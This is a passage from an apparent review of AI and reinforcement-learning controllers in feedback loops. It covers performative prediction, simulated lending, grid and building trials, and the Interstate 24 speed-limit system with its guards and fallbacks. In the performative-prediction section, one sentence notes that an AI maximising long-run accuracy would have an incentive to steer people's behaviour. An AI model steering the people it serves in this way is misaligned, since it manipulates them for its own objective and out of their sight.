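To illustrate equal impact, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 American households from 2002 to 2020, with incomes drawn from census data for three racial groups. A simulated lender offered mortgages of 3.5 times income. It approved everyone for the first two years, then retrained a scoring model each year on past defaults and on whether income exceeded $15,000. Over five trials, default rates fell to similar levels for all three groups.

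This seems to be weak evidence that a real lender would achieve equal impact. The simulation draws a new income for each household every year, so a poor household may be well off a year later. The repayment formula makes default rare. A household that gets a loan has a 90% chance of repaying it at an income of $15,000, and almost always repays at $50,000. Nineteen years are also too few to show where an average will settle.

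One of their example scorecards could make exclusion permanent. It gives 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the household's average default rate, and a household needs more than 0.4 points for a loan. A household that earns more than $15,000 and has defaulted on both of its two loans scores −2.4. If the lender kept using this scorecard, the household could not improve its record without a new loan, so its chance of getting one would stay at zero, much like the second user's chance of getting the charger.

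### Testing connected AI systems

*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for testing such loops. The user describes the AI system, the population, the filter and the connections between them. The software can also model several AI systems at once, such as one that sets incentives for ride-hailing drivers and another that sets them for passengers.

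The main test is for contraction on average. It compares two copies of the loop that start in different states but receive the same random draws. If the distance between them halves with probability one half and grows by 20% otherwise, it changes by an average factor of (0.5 + 1.2)/2 = 0.85. The loop passes if, for some constant C below 1, the average factor is less than C for every pair of states.

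The software estimates C by simulation, and it estimates the distribution of the loop's output for several input settings. In one example, the controller is a neural network, and two groups of 20 users respond differently to its signal.

Nazarov and colleagues call the results guarantees, which seems too strong for an estimate based on only a sample of the states. They acknowledge that estimating C for large systems is the main limitation. Some methods work for neural networks of any size, but nobody has bounded their error in advance.

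### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Many AI systems make forecasts, and engineers retrain them on new data. If people act on the forecasts, each new model changes the data used to train the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and analyses what happens when engineers keep retraining.

Suppose a model forecasts petrol demand relative to an ordinary week, and the forecast θ itself shifts average demand to μ + ε·θ. If drivers fill up early when they hear that demand will be high, ε is positive. If they drive less to avoid the queues, ε is negative. Each new model forecasts the average of the latest data, so

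θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

With μ = 10 and a first forecast of zero, the forecasts are as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| ε = 1.1 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 61.1 | 77.2 |
| ε = −1.2 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | −9.0 |

At ε = 0.5 the forecasts settle at 20, which then comes true. At ε = 1.1 they grow without limit, and at ε = −1.2 they swing more and more widely around 4.5. Each round of retraining multiplies by ε the gap between the current forecast and the one that would come true, so the forecasts converge exactly when ε is between −1 and 1.

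The general theorem, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present it, uses three quantities.

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the distribution of the data can move per unit change in the model's parameters.
- γ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises at least as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most that its slope can change per unit change in the data.

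Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, which gives the limit of 1 in the petrol example (ignoring the sign of ε). Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

Convergence is slow when the factor multiplying the error each round is close to 1. A factor of 0.5 reduces the initial error to 1% in about seven rounds, but a factor of 0.95 takes about 90. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also links this factor to whether a model's stated uncertainty ranges can be valid once retraining settles.

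Smaller updates can stabilise the forecasts when people act against them. At ε = −1.2, if engineers move each forecast only halfway towards the latest average, the forecasts go 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55 and settle almost at once. The same method fails at ε = 1.1, where the forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, because even a small step towards the new data moves the forecast further from the one that would come true.

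A stable model is also not always the best one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change them. Suppose again that ε = 0.5, but the variance of demand is 2θ, so that higher forecasts make people less predictable. The stable forecast of 20 has an average squared error of 40. A forecast of 16 is 2 too low on average, but its average squared error is only 4 + 32 = 36. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this improvement steering, because it comes from changing people's behaviour instead of predicting it better. An AI that maximises long-run accuracy would have an incentive to steer, even if no one intended it to.

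### Thresholds

Economists showed in the 1950s that if outcomes change continuously with a forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is published. But many decisions depend on thresholds, so outcomes can jump. Suppose 20 cars a minute take a road when an app forecasts more than 50, and 80 take it otherwise. Then no single forecast will come true.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so their reaction to a forecast isn't smooth. Instead of assuming smoothness, they let the forecaster choose at random between several models. In the road example, the app could choose at random between forecasts just above and just below 50. Average traffic would then match the average forecast, and no fixed forecast would have a noticeably smaller squared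 error on the resulting data, but every forecast would be wrong by about 30 cars.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar, more general conclusion that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, in a statistical sense, but that the predictions are often undesirable.

Farina and Perdomo's method finds a stable mixture however people react, as long as the loss is convex. The number of models it must deploy grows roughly as the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required accuracy. For ten parameters and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, this is on the order of 70 deployments, ignoring constant factors. A platform releasing a few dozen models a year would need about two years. The usual loss functions for neural networks are not convex in the network's parameters, so these theorems do not directly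 cover most learned controllers.

### When the control policy changes the plant

*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) extends the idea from forecasts to control. In its model, the policy changes the plant's dynamics. For example, other investors may copy a famous investor's strategy, which changes how prices move. A policy is defined as stable if it is the best policy for the dynamics it creates.

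They prove that exactly one such policy exists if a weighted sum of the dynamics' sensitivities to the policy, over the whole planning period, is small enough. Early reactions matter more because their effects carry forward. A disturbance that grows by 20% a step is 38 times as large after 20 steps, while one that shrinks by 20% a step falls to about 1% of its original size. For unstable plants, the condition therefore requires people's reactions to be much weaker early in the period than later.

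A training method based on repeated small updates converges to the stable policy under the same condition. Cai and colleagues tested it on a simulated investment problem. Their proof assumes that the policy affects only the random variation around the average dynamics. This seems restrictive for electricity pricing, where prices are often meant to change average behaviour.

### Do real populations fit the assumptions?

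The ergodicity theorems assume that users communicate only in response to the broadcast signal. Suppose each of 1,000 households has a 50% probability of turning on its heating. If they decide independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 16 households. If they all copy one household, the total is either 0 or 1,000, even though each household's probability is still 50%. Identical software in many homes could have a similar effect even if neighbours never talk to each other.

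People may also coordinate to influence the controller. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, develops strategies for users of a music service to act together and make its recommendation system favour emerging artists. A proof that assumes users act independently would not cover this case.

Assuming fixed response probabilities is also a problem, because people's responses change as they sleep, move house and learn. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues, 2020) shows that small changes in response have a limited effect on the long-run distribution. The bound multiplies the size of the change by 1/(1 − r), where r is the factor by which differences between starting states shrink each step. The multiplier is 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99, so the guarantee is weaker when those differences shrink slowly.

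One simulation applied this approach to a search for a missing person in Melbourne, in which parked cars switched tag readers on and off. Each car's long-run share of the work did not depend on its starting state. Cars running a fixed program fit the theory better than households do, because a household that installs a battery may change its response by far more than a small perturbation.

The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that people react only to the current model. But drivers whom an app has misled several times may ignore its next forecast, even if the model has improved.

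Even where the assumptions hold, the effect of a bad start may take too long to fade. If a lender makes one decision a year and the effect shrinks by 5% each time, 13% of the initial disadvantage remains after 40 years of borrowing.

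## Controlled experiments in simulators and on real equipment

Experiments can check the assumptions behind a proof, but a simulator often has the same assumptions built into it. Most experiments on learned controllers still use simulators, because operators won't let anyone train a controller from scratch on a working grid. A few trials have used real heating and cooling equipment, and their results have been more mixed.

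### RL against Lyapunov design on a simulated grid

After a disturbance, generators in different parts of a large grid can swing against each other, and undamped swings can end in a blackout. A wide-area damping controller reads the state of the whole grid and adjusts the setpoints of power stations to damp the swings. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha, 2025) designs one such controller with RL and another with a Lyapunov function, and compares them on simulated grids with 9 and 39 buses that get about two-thirds of their power from wind and solar.

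Both methods produce a matrix of gains that turns the grid's state into adjustments. The Lyapunov design calculates the matrix from the grid's equations. The RL program finds it by trial and error over 4,000 simulated runs on the smaller grid and 5,000 on the larger. The results for the smaller grid, converted to hertz on a 60 Hz system, were as follows.

| Disturbance | Deviation with existing controllers only | With Lyapunov design added | With RL added |
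|---|---|---|---|
| Load up 70% | 0.90 Hz | 0.24 Hz | 0.22 Hz |
| Load down 50% | 0.78 Hz | 0.22 Hz | 0.23 Hz |
| Load up 60%, sunlight down 10% | 1.14 Hz | 0.16 Hz | 0.17 Hz |

On the larger grid, both designs cut the deviation by at least 97%, though the load changed by only 0.1% to 4%. Across all six disturbances, the Lyapunov design did slightly better in four, RL did slightly better in one, and they tied in the other. They differed mainly in computing time. The Lyapunov design took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 53 seconds for the larger, while RL took 6.3 and 8.3 hours.

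Nadeem and colleagues call the RL method model-free because it never uses the grid's equations directly, but it was trained on a simulator built from those equations. Training for the smaller grid takes up to 22 hours of disturbed operation, which would not be possible on a real grid. In practice, then, this kind of RL needs an accurate model about as much as the competing method does.

Nadeem and colleagues count a stability guarantee, which RL lacks, among the advantages of the Lyapunov design. The guarantee seems to need a repair, because its central inequality would have to hold for disturbances of any size, which no controller can achieve. Removing the disturbance terms leaves a standard proof for the linearised grid.

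Neither test included communication delays or cyber-attacks. That is a serious omission for a controller that relies on measurements from hundreds of kilometres away, since delay alone can make a stable loop unstable. The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE started, also rank controllers on simulated grids, so a high score there is open to similar doubt.

### What the simulator leaves out

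Engineers can directly measure part of the gap between a simulator and real equipment. In *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) fitted a simulator to data from a two-storey, 68,000-square-foot building with 127 devices. Over six hours, the simulated temperature drifted just over half a degree from the real building's.

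That is a good forecast, but it may not be accurate enough for training a controller. Controllers often save energy by keeping rooms near the edge of the comfort range, where half a degree matters. Training also selects actions that score well in the simulator, including any that score well only because the simulator is wrong, so the simulator's errors may be larger than average for the actions a trained controller takes.

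A trial in a house near Madrid showed more concretely what can go wrong. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained an RL controller on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the house. The controller then ran the heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026 with the occupants at home. Every half hour, it set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the valves to each part of the floor.

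In an earlier study, the team changed the insulation, windows and materials of a simulated house after training the controller. The controller used more energy but mostly kept comfort violations to around 0.1 °C on average, and to about 0.5 °C in the worst case. So it coped well with wrong parameter values, but most of the surprises in the real house were of other kinds.

- Two of the measurements used in training were unavailable in the house, so the team had to retrain the controller without them.
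- The relays that operated the valves sat in a metal enclosure with poor Wi-Fi reception. A lost connection could leave a valve in its old position until the next decision, half an hour later.
- Sunlight through a large glass façade heated the living room in ways that the twin did not reproduce well.
- Moisture from showers spread through open bathroom doors and produced humidity readings that the first simulations had not included.
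- People who felt no immediate change after adjusting the heating could adjust it again, which worked against the controller.

The valves also took one to two minutes to move, whereas in the simulator they moved instantly. This made almost no difference because decisions were half an hour apart.

Manjavacas and colleagues report that the controller transferred to the house without fine-tuning. It did not train on the real heating system, but the team had revised the simulator's weather and humidity after comparing them with measurements from the house, and this improved the controller's performance there. Moving a controller straight from the first simulator to the house would have been a harder test.

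Temperatures stayed mostly within the comfort range, with brief peaks less than 1 °C above it in one bathroom area. The weather was mild, and some rooms kept warming after their valves had closed, so it is unclear how much the controller contributed to this result. The team did not run an ordinary controller in the house for comparison. The trial is good evidence that such software can operate in an occupied house, but it did not measure energy savings there.

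### A factory heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a proper baseline on a heating network in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity. A good controller would run the combined units when electricity is expensive and store the heat for later.

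The RL controller supervised conventional controllers, which continued to handle pumps, valves and temperatures. Every 180 seconds it chose one of three settings for each of the four devices (for the store, for example, charging, idling or discharging). It could not switch off a heat and power unit that had run for less than three hours.

The factory's existing rules were the fallback. In production mode, they took over if the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank went outside 45–85 °C, and RL resumed once it was back in range. When the network heated only the building, the lower limit was 40 °C.

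Before the trial, the team fitted the simulator to data from the real plant. In a two-day check, its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests the model was missing something or some measurements were wrong.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | RL, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | RL, 3 real days |
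|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, RL cut operating cost by 18% and did better than the rule-based controller on every measure except run length (shorter runs cause more wear). On the real plant, RL cost 4% more to operate than the rule-based one, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It did better only on CO₂ emissions, which remained slightly lower.

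RL was slightly more efficient on the real plant than in simulation, but the rules' efficiency rose by five percentage points. Part of the reversal may have occurred because the simulator underestimated the rules' efficiency, or because conditions on the three real days happened to suit them. Simulator errors can distort results for the baseline as well as for the AI.

Lademann and colleagues found that the controller used the store constantly, often switching between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. This kept temperatures steadier but did little to exploit changes in the electricity price. They suggest three causes: the controller had no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term cost, and the discount factor made later savings count for too little.

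RL multiplies a future reward by the discount factor once for each step until the reward arrives. If the factor were 0.99, a saving six hours away, or 120 steps of 180 seconds, would count for 30% of its value. With one-minute steps, the same saving would count for less than 3%. This is one reason more frequent decisions can make it harder to learn to control a slow plant. The team chose 180 seconds partly to keep the simulation fast, and did not test whether it was the right interval for the plant.

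These three causes explain why the controller made poor use of prices in both settings, but not why it did worse in reality. Lademann and colleagues attribute that difference to the simulation model.

The real trial lasted only three days, too short to cover the difference between weekdays and weekends, which the seven-day training periods were meant to capture. The team controlled the heat demand but not the starting temperatures in the tanks, so a cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily be chance. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss as chance, though it also comes from a single run.

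The real figures also include any time when the fallback rules were in control, so they measure RL and the rules together. The paper doesn't say how often that happened. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material*, published data from simulated and real runs of two other controllers on the same network, one of them MPC. Those runs could help show whether the gap is specific to RL.

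### Alternate days at two cooling plants

The best-designed trials are now several years old. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at two cooling plants, one at a university and the other serving a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months.

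Alternating between the controllers exposes both to similar weather and demand. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch to exclude the previous controller's lingering effects, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, one site used about 9% less energy and the other 13% less.

The AI learned from the plants' records rather than from a simulator, and it retrained every day. At first, its neural networks did not account for the effects of its actions, because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings and the records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Training only on data from the AI's own decisions helped, even though there was about a tenth as much of it. To keep the data varied, the AI chose actions with uncertain but promising results in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day.

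The team gave the AI 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could satisfy the limits on actions with certainty by discarding any option that broke them. For the limits on measurements, ten neural networks each predicted the result of an option, and the AI added the standard deviation of the predictions to their average before comparing the total with the limit. If the limit was 45 °F and the average prediction was 44.6 °F, the option would pass with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F but not with one of 0.5 °F. The AI kept measurements within these limits about as often as the existing rules did.

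The limits were difficult to write down. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, and others prohibited actions that were routine under the existing rules. Luo and colleagues had to correct the limits with Trane and the building managers during the trial. People who can recognise a bad situation may still be unable to list every one in advance.

The existing rules controlled each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the AI take over. Control went back to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff at either company could also hand control back manually if they were uncomfortable with the AI's recommendations. After such a handback, Trane had to flip the switch again to let the AI resume control. The paper doesn't report the number of handbacks, so readers can't work out how reliable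 the AI was.

Some of the savings have a clear physical explanation. The AI often ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water. This used more energy at the towers but saved even more at the chillers. The AI also learned that one sensor read 2 °F too high and adjusted the setpoint to compensate. This correction helps until a technician recalibrates the sensor, then causes an error until the AI is retrained.

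### RL against MPC in a house

Later home trials have been smaller. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, counted only 43 days of earlier RL testing in homes, across four published studies. Thirty of those days came from one Swiss trial, which reported energy savings of 26–32%. The other three trials lasted three to five days each.

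Mulayim and colleagues then tested RL and MPC for about a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each controller changed the thermostat setpoint of a heat pump once an hour. The baseline was the thermostat following the occupants' own settings.

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.4%) |
| Energy saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
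| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. More than half of RL's saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler, which the occupants could have done themselves by turning down the thermostat. They reported discomfort three times during the RL month. The first came on the second day, when the house got cold and the controller began to give comfort more weight. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C.

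The comparison between controllers is weaker than in the Trane trials. Baseline and MPC days alternated during the winter of 2022–23, but RL ran two years later, in January and February 2025. Adjusting for temperature removes some of the difference between winters, but it doesn't account for differences in sunshine or occupant behavior.

Failures in measurement or outside software also forced Mulayim and colleagues to interrupt RL five times, for a total of about seven days. They left days with such problems out of the energy analysis, so the reported saving is what RL achieves when everything works. A prospective buyer would also need to know the saving over the whole month.

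Interruptions are a particular problem for controllers that keep learning. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as carried out, such a controller learns the wrong effect for that command, whereas a fixed controller only loses one action. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. Their RL controller did wrongly learn that sunshine cooled the house, though they attribute this to uninformative data and to mismatches between planned and actual heating.

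The controller's model had a fixed physical structure, which limited the damage from bad parameters like this one. A separate rule prevented either controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

### How much of the gain comes from learning

The table below compares the five trials on real equipment. In the trial by Silvestri and colleagues (described earlier, based on the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues), the controller regulated the temperature of the water supplied to a cooling system built into the building's structure.

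| Trial | Plant | What the AI set | Baseline | Time under AI control | Result | Interventions and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two cooling plants | Setpoints and equipment in use | Existing rules, tuned beforehand | About 45 days per site | 9% and 13% less energy | Automatic or manual return to the rules |
| Silvestri and colleagues | Cooling in the building's structure | Water temperature | Best rule-based controller | Two months | 68% better temperature control, no extra energy | – |
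| Mulayim and colleagues | Heat pump in a house | Thermostat setpoint | Ordinary thermostat | About one month | 20.9% less energy, or 8.0% allowing for cooler rooms | Five outages, 17 °C minimum setpoint |
| Lademann and colleagues | Factory heating network | Mode and setpoint of four devices | Existing rules | 3 days | 4% higher cost, larger temperature shortfall | Rules took over outside temperature limits |
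| Manjavacas and colleagues | Underfloor heating in a house | Water temperature and valves | None on site | 13 days | Mostly within comfort range | Wi-Fi dropouts, changes by occupants |

The Indiana house experiment gives the most direct estimate of what learning adds. Its RL controller was a kind of MPC whose model and objective weights changed as it ran. The other MPC controller used the same type of model but kept it fixed. The RL controller saved 2.8 percentage points more than the other before adjusting for indoor temperature and 3.2 points less after, and neither difference was statistically significant. So most of the gain over the thermostat seems to come from planning ahead and accepting cooler rooms, neither of which requires a controller that keeps learning.

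RL may instead be cheaper to install. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that adding another house would take six days of engineering with RL and nine with MPC. They also say that a day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. At that price, neither controller is worth installing in an ordinary house to save energy unless somebody automates nearly all of the work.

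Mulayim and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where RL cut energy use by 48% and a form of MPC cut it by more than 50%. When two quite different controllers both save about half the energy, the most likely explanation is that the baseline was wasteful. The owner still benefits from the savings, but better fixed rules might have achieved much of them at lower cost.

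The Trane result is harder to explain this way, because engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trial. But those rules kept the cooling-tower water setpoint constant, while the AI varied it with conditions. A simple formula that lowered the setpoint in cool weather might have achieved part of the 9–13% saving. The AI system also used hand-written rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to choose how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test each part of their system separately, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from the neural networks.

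A fairer test would alternate between three controllers: the existing rules, the same rules after an engineer has spent as long improving them as the AI team spent on the AI, and the AI itself. The difference between the last two would be a reasonable estimate of what learning adds. The trial would take 50% longer for the same number of days per controller, which seems a small burden for an owner with many buildings.

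### How long a trial would have to be

Energy savings show up within weeks, but rare failures may take longer to appear. If a controller fails each day with probability p, independently of other days, the chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of no failures in n days is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives exact values, since the approximation is poor for very short trials.

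| Days without a failure | 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 90 | 3.3% |

Even 90 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one day in 30. None of the five trials ran nearly long enough to measure the rate of a failure that happens once a year. The Indiana house had five outages. If they were independent, they are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a month.

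A single building would have to run for about 30 years without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in ten years. A hundred buildings could provide the same number of days in less than four months. But those days would not be independent if all the buildings ran the same software, because a bad update or a heatwave could affect them all at once. Four months would also miss at least half the year's weather. The Trane trials ran mostly between seasons, and Luo and colleagues found that the AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

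For controllers that exist to handle disturbances, n should count disturbances instead of days. A damping controller on a quiet grid could go months without facing a large disturbance. If it then handled 20 of them without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 14% per disturbance. Simulators can produce thousands of disturbances overnight, but only of the kinds their designers thought to include.

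Engineers can test a fallback much faster than they can test an AI, because they can trigger it on purpose. If 300 forced handovers all succeed, the handover's failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the AI fails on at most one day in 30, and the two kinds of failure are independent, there would be one unprotected failure in about 3,000 days, or eight years. A faulty sensor could make the failures dependent by misleading the AI and hiding the problem from the fallback, so some of the forced handovers should include false readings. Engineers could have tested the fallbacks in the Darmstadt and Trane systems this way, but neither paper reports such a test.

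## Records of AI controllers in regular service

A controller in regular service can build up the years of operation that a trial lacks. But its operator decides what to record and publish, and rarely keeps a second controller running for comparison. The most detailed public record comes from a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, where a learned controller began setting speed limits on 8 March 2024.

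### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The controlled stretch of Interstate 24 is 17 miles long and carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. It has 67 overhead gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound (towards Nashville) and 33 eastbound. Lower speed limits on the approach to a queue give drivers time to slow down, which should prevent rear-end crashes. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the system. It made about 35 million decisions and affected 28 million trips in its first six months.

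Each gantry has its own controller, but all 67 use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives the traffic speed and density near its own gantry and the next one upstream, plus the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers run in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so limits can drop at one gantry after another behind a queue.

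The team trained the network with reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator, using eight controllers upstream of a busy merge. Heavy traffic built up a queue for one simulated hour, then the inflow halved. The reward penalised high speed limits in congestion and favoured gradual slowdowns, as well as high limits when the road was clear. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though those drivers also slow the cars behind them. The same network then controlled 34 gantries in a simulation of the full westbound route. From January 2024 it received live data from the road, but its decisions did not reach the signs until March.

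### Action masking and three guards

US traffic-sign rules allow speed limits to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. Action masking enforces this by removing forbidden options before the network chooses. If the next gantry downstream shows 30, the network can choose only 30 or 40. Three safety guards then check the choice and correct it if necessary.

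| Guard | When it acts | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | The network picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic | Posts the actual traffic speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10, within the 10 mph rule | The network picks 30 but traffic moves at 47, so the sign shows 50 (or 40 if the next one shows 30) |
| Maximum limit | The choice is above the maximum for that section | Posts the maximum | 70 becomes 55 |
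| Debounce | One gantry shows a higher limit than both its neighbours | Lowers it to the higher of the two neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The traffic centre's software checks the limits again and posts them without a person approving each one. Operators can still lower the maximum, for example during roadworks.

The speed-matching guard also restricts what the AI can achieve. The traffic centre wants speed limits that it can easily explain to motorists, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual ways of breaking up stop-and-go waves. They cite an earlier algorithm on the Dutch A12 motorway, based on the theory of these waves, that resolved nearly 80% of them when it was active. The Nashville system, by contrast, mostly warns drivers about queues.

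### What "up to 98% of the time" measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the AI operates up to 98% of the time, meaning that up to 98% of its decisions reached the signs without a guard changing them. This figure excludes gantries with a maximum speed below 70 mph, and the full results are less impressive.

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
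| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the slower sections is reasonable, because the network was never trained on their lower maximums. It keeps choosing 70 there on a clear road, and the guard harmlessly corrects it. The peak-hour figures matter more than the whole-day ones, since a program that always posted 70 would also score well at night. Even at the 70 mph gantries, the guards changed 13.5% of eastbound decisions at peak hours, compared with 2.4% over the whole day.

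The 98% also counts every masked choice as the network's own, so it does not show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without masking. In the system's first months, Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* reported that the AI still sometimes made suggestions that would break the law.

The count of 35 million decisions overstates how much the system has been tested. It makes a decision at each of 67 gantries every 30 seconds, or about 193,000 a day, and most repeat the one before. A better measure is the number of unexpected slowdowns, such as those after crashes. The team identified 546 of these between 1 January and 20 June 2024, or about three a day, but the AI was not yet controlling the signs for the first ten weeks of that period.

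### Comparison with the older algorithm

Before March 2024, the signs followed a rule-based algorithm that displayed limits close to the actual traffic speed. To compare it with the AI controller, the team ran the old algorithm on the same radar data without letting it control the signs. The test covered seven westbound gantries during the morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024. Cameras along that stretch recorded traffic in much finer detail than the radar, so the team could reconstruct the traffic a driver would have met after each gantry.

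If traffic fell below 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign should have shown 30. The learned controller showed 30 in 88.6% of these cases and the old rules in 74.4%, so the AI missed fewer than half as many slowdowns. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. Both algorithms were compared on the same traffic, so this is good evidence that the AI gives better warnings. It doesn't show which would produce better traffic, because drivers only ever responded to the AI's signs.

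The measured success rate rose to 98.0% when the team judged the AI with the same radar data that it used for control. An evaluation that relies on the controller's own sensors can miss the controller's errors, and many operators have no second set of sensors to reveal them. The AI would also have performed better with camera data as its input, giving correct warnings in 94.0% of cases without any retraining.

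The AI also reacted to unexpected slowdowns in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rules. Reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of a possible crash and check the cameras.

### Crashes and delays

The crash figures are better evidence about the signs than about the AI. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs started on 20 June 2023 with the year after, and the learned controller ran for only about 28% of that second year.

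| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Signs active (showing a reduced limit) | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs inactive (showing the maximum) | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes (those that follow an earlier crash) | 7.2 | 3.6 |

For the year before the signs were installed, "active" means the times when the algorithm would have lowered the speed limit. The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but that figure isn't in its crash table, and the total hardly changed. The figure seems to be the difference between the 14% fall while the signs were active and the 12% rise while they were not.

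Even so, the signs may have prevented crashes. Crashes fell by 14% while traffic grew by 6.6%, and the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) notes that crashes rose by about 9% and 19% on two nearby motorways. But the 14% fall was from about 221 crashes to 190 in a year. If crashes are independent, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 20, so a drop of 31 is not clear evidence of an effect.

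The department, which operates the road, also compared each phase of the project with the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | How the system chose limits | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Rules, in the first months of the signs | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Rules, in the new decision-support software | −1% | 0% |
| March to December 2024 | Learned controller | −16% | −23% |

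The first phase would look less like the third if the AI had caused most of the improvement. The larger fall in rear-end crashes is consistent with better warnings, but serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the third phase, and the estimated cost of all crashes rose by 14%, or $32 million. The department attributes the higher cost mainly to the serious injuries. At its own cost per crash, however, three more serious-injury crashes would add $3.8 million and one fewer fatal crash would save $13.2 million, so something else must explain the increase.

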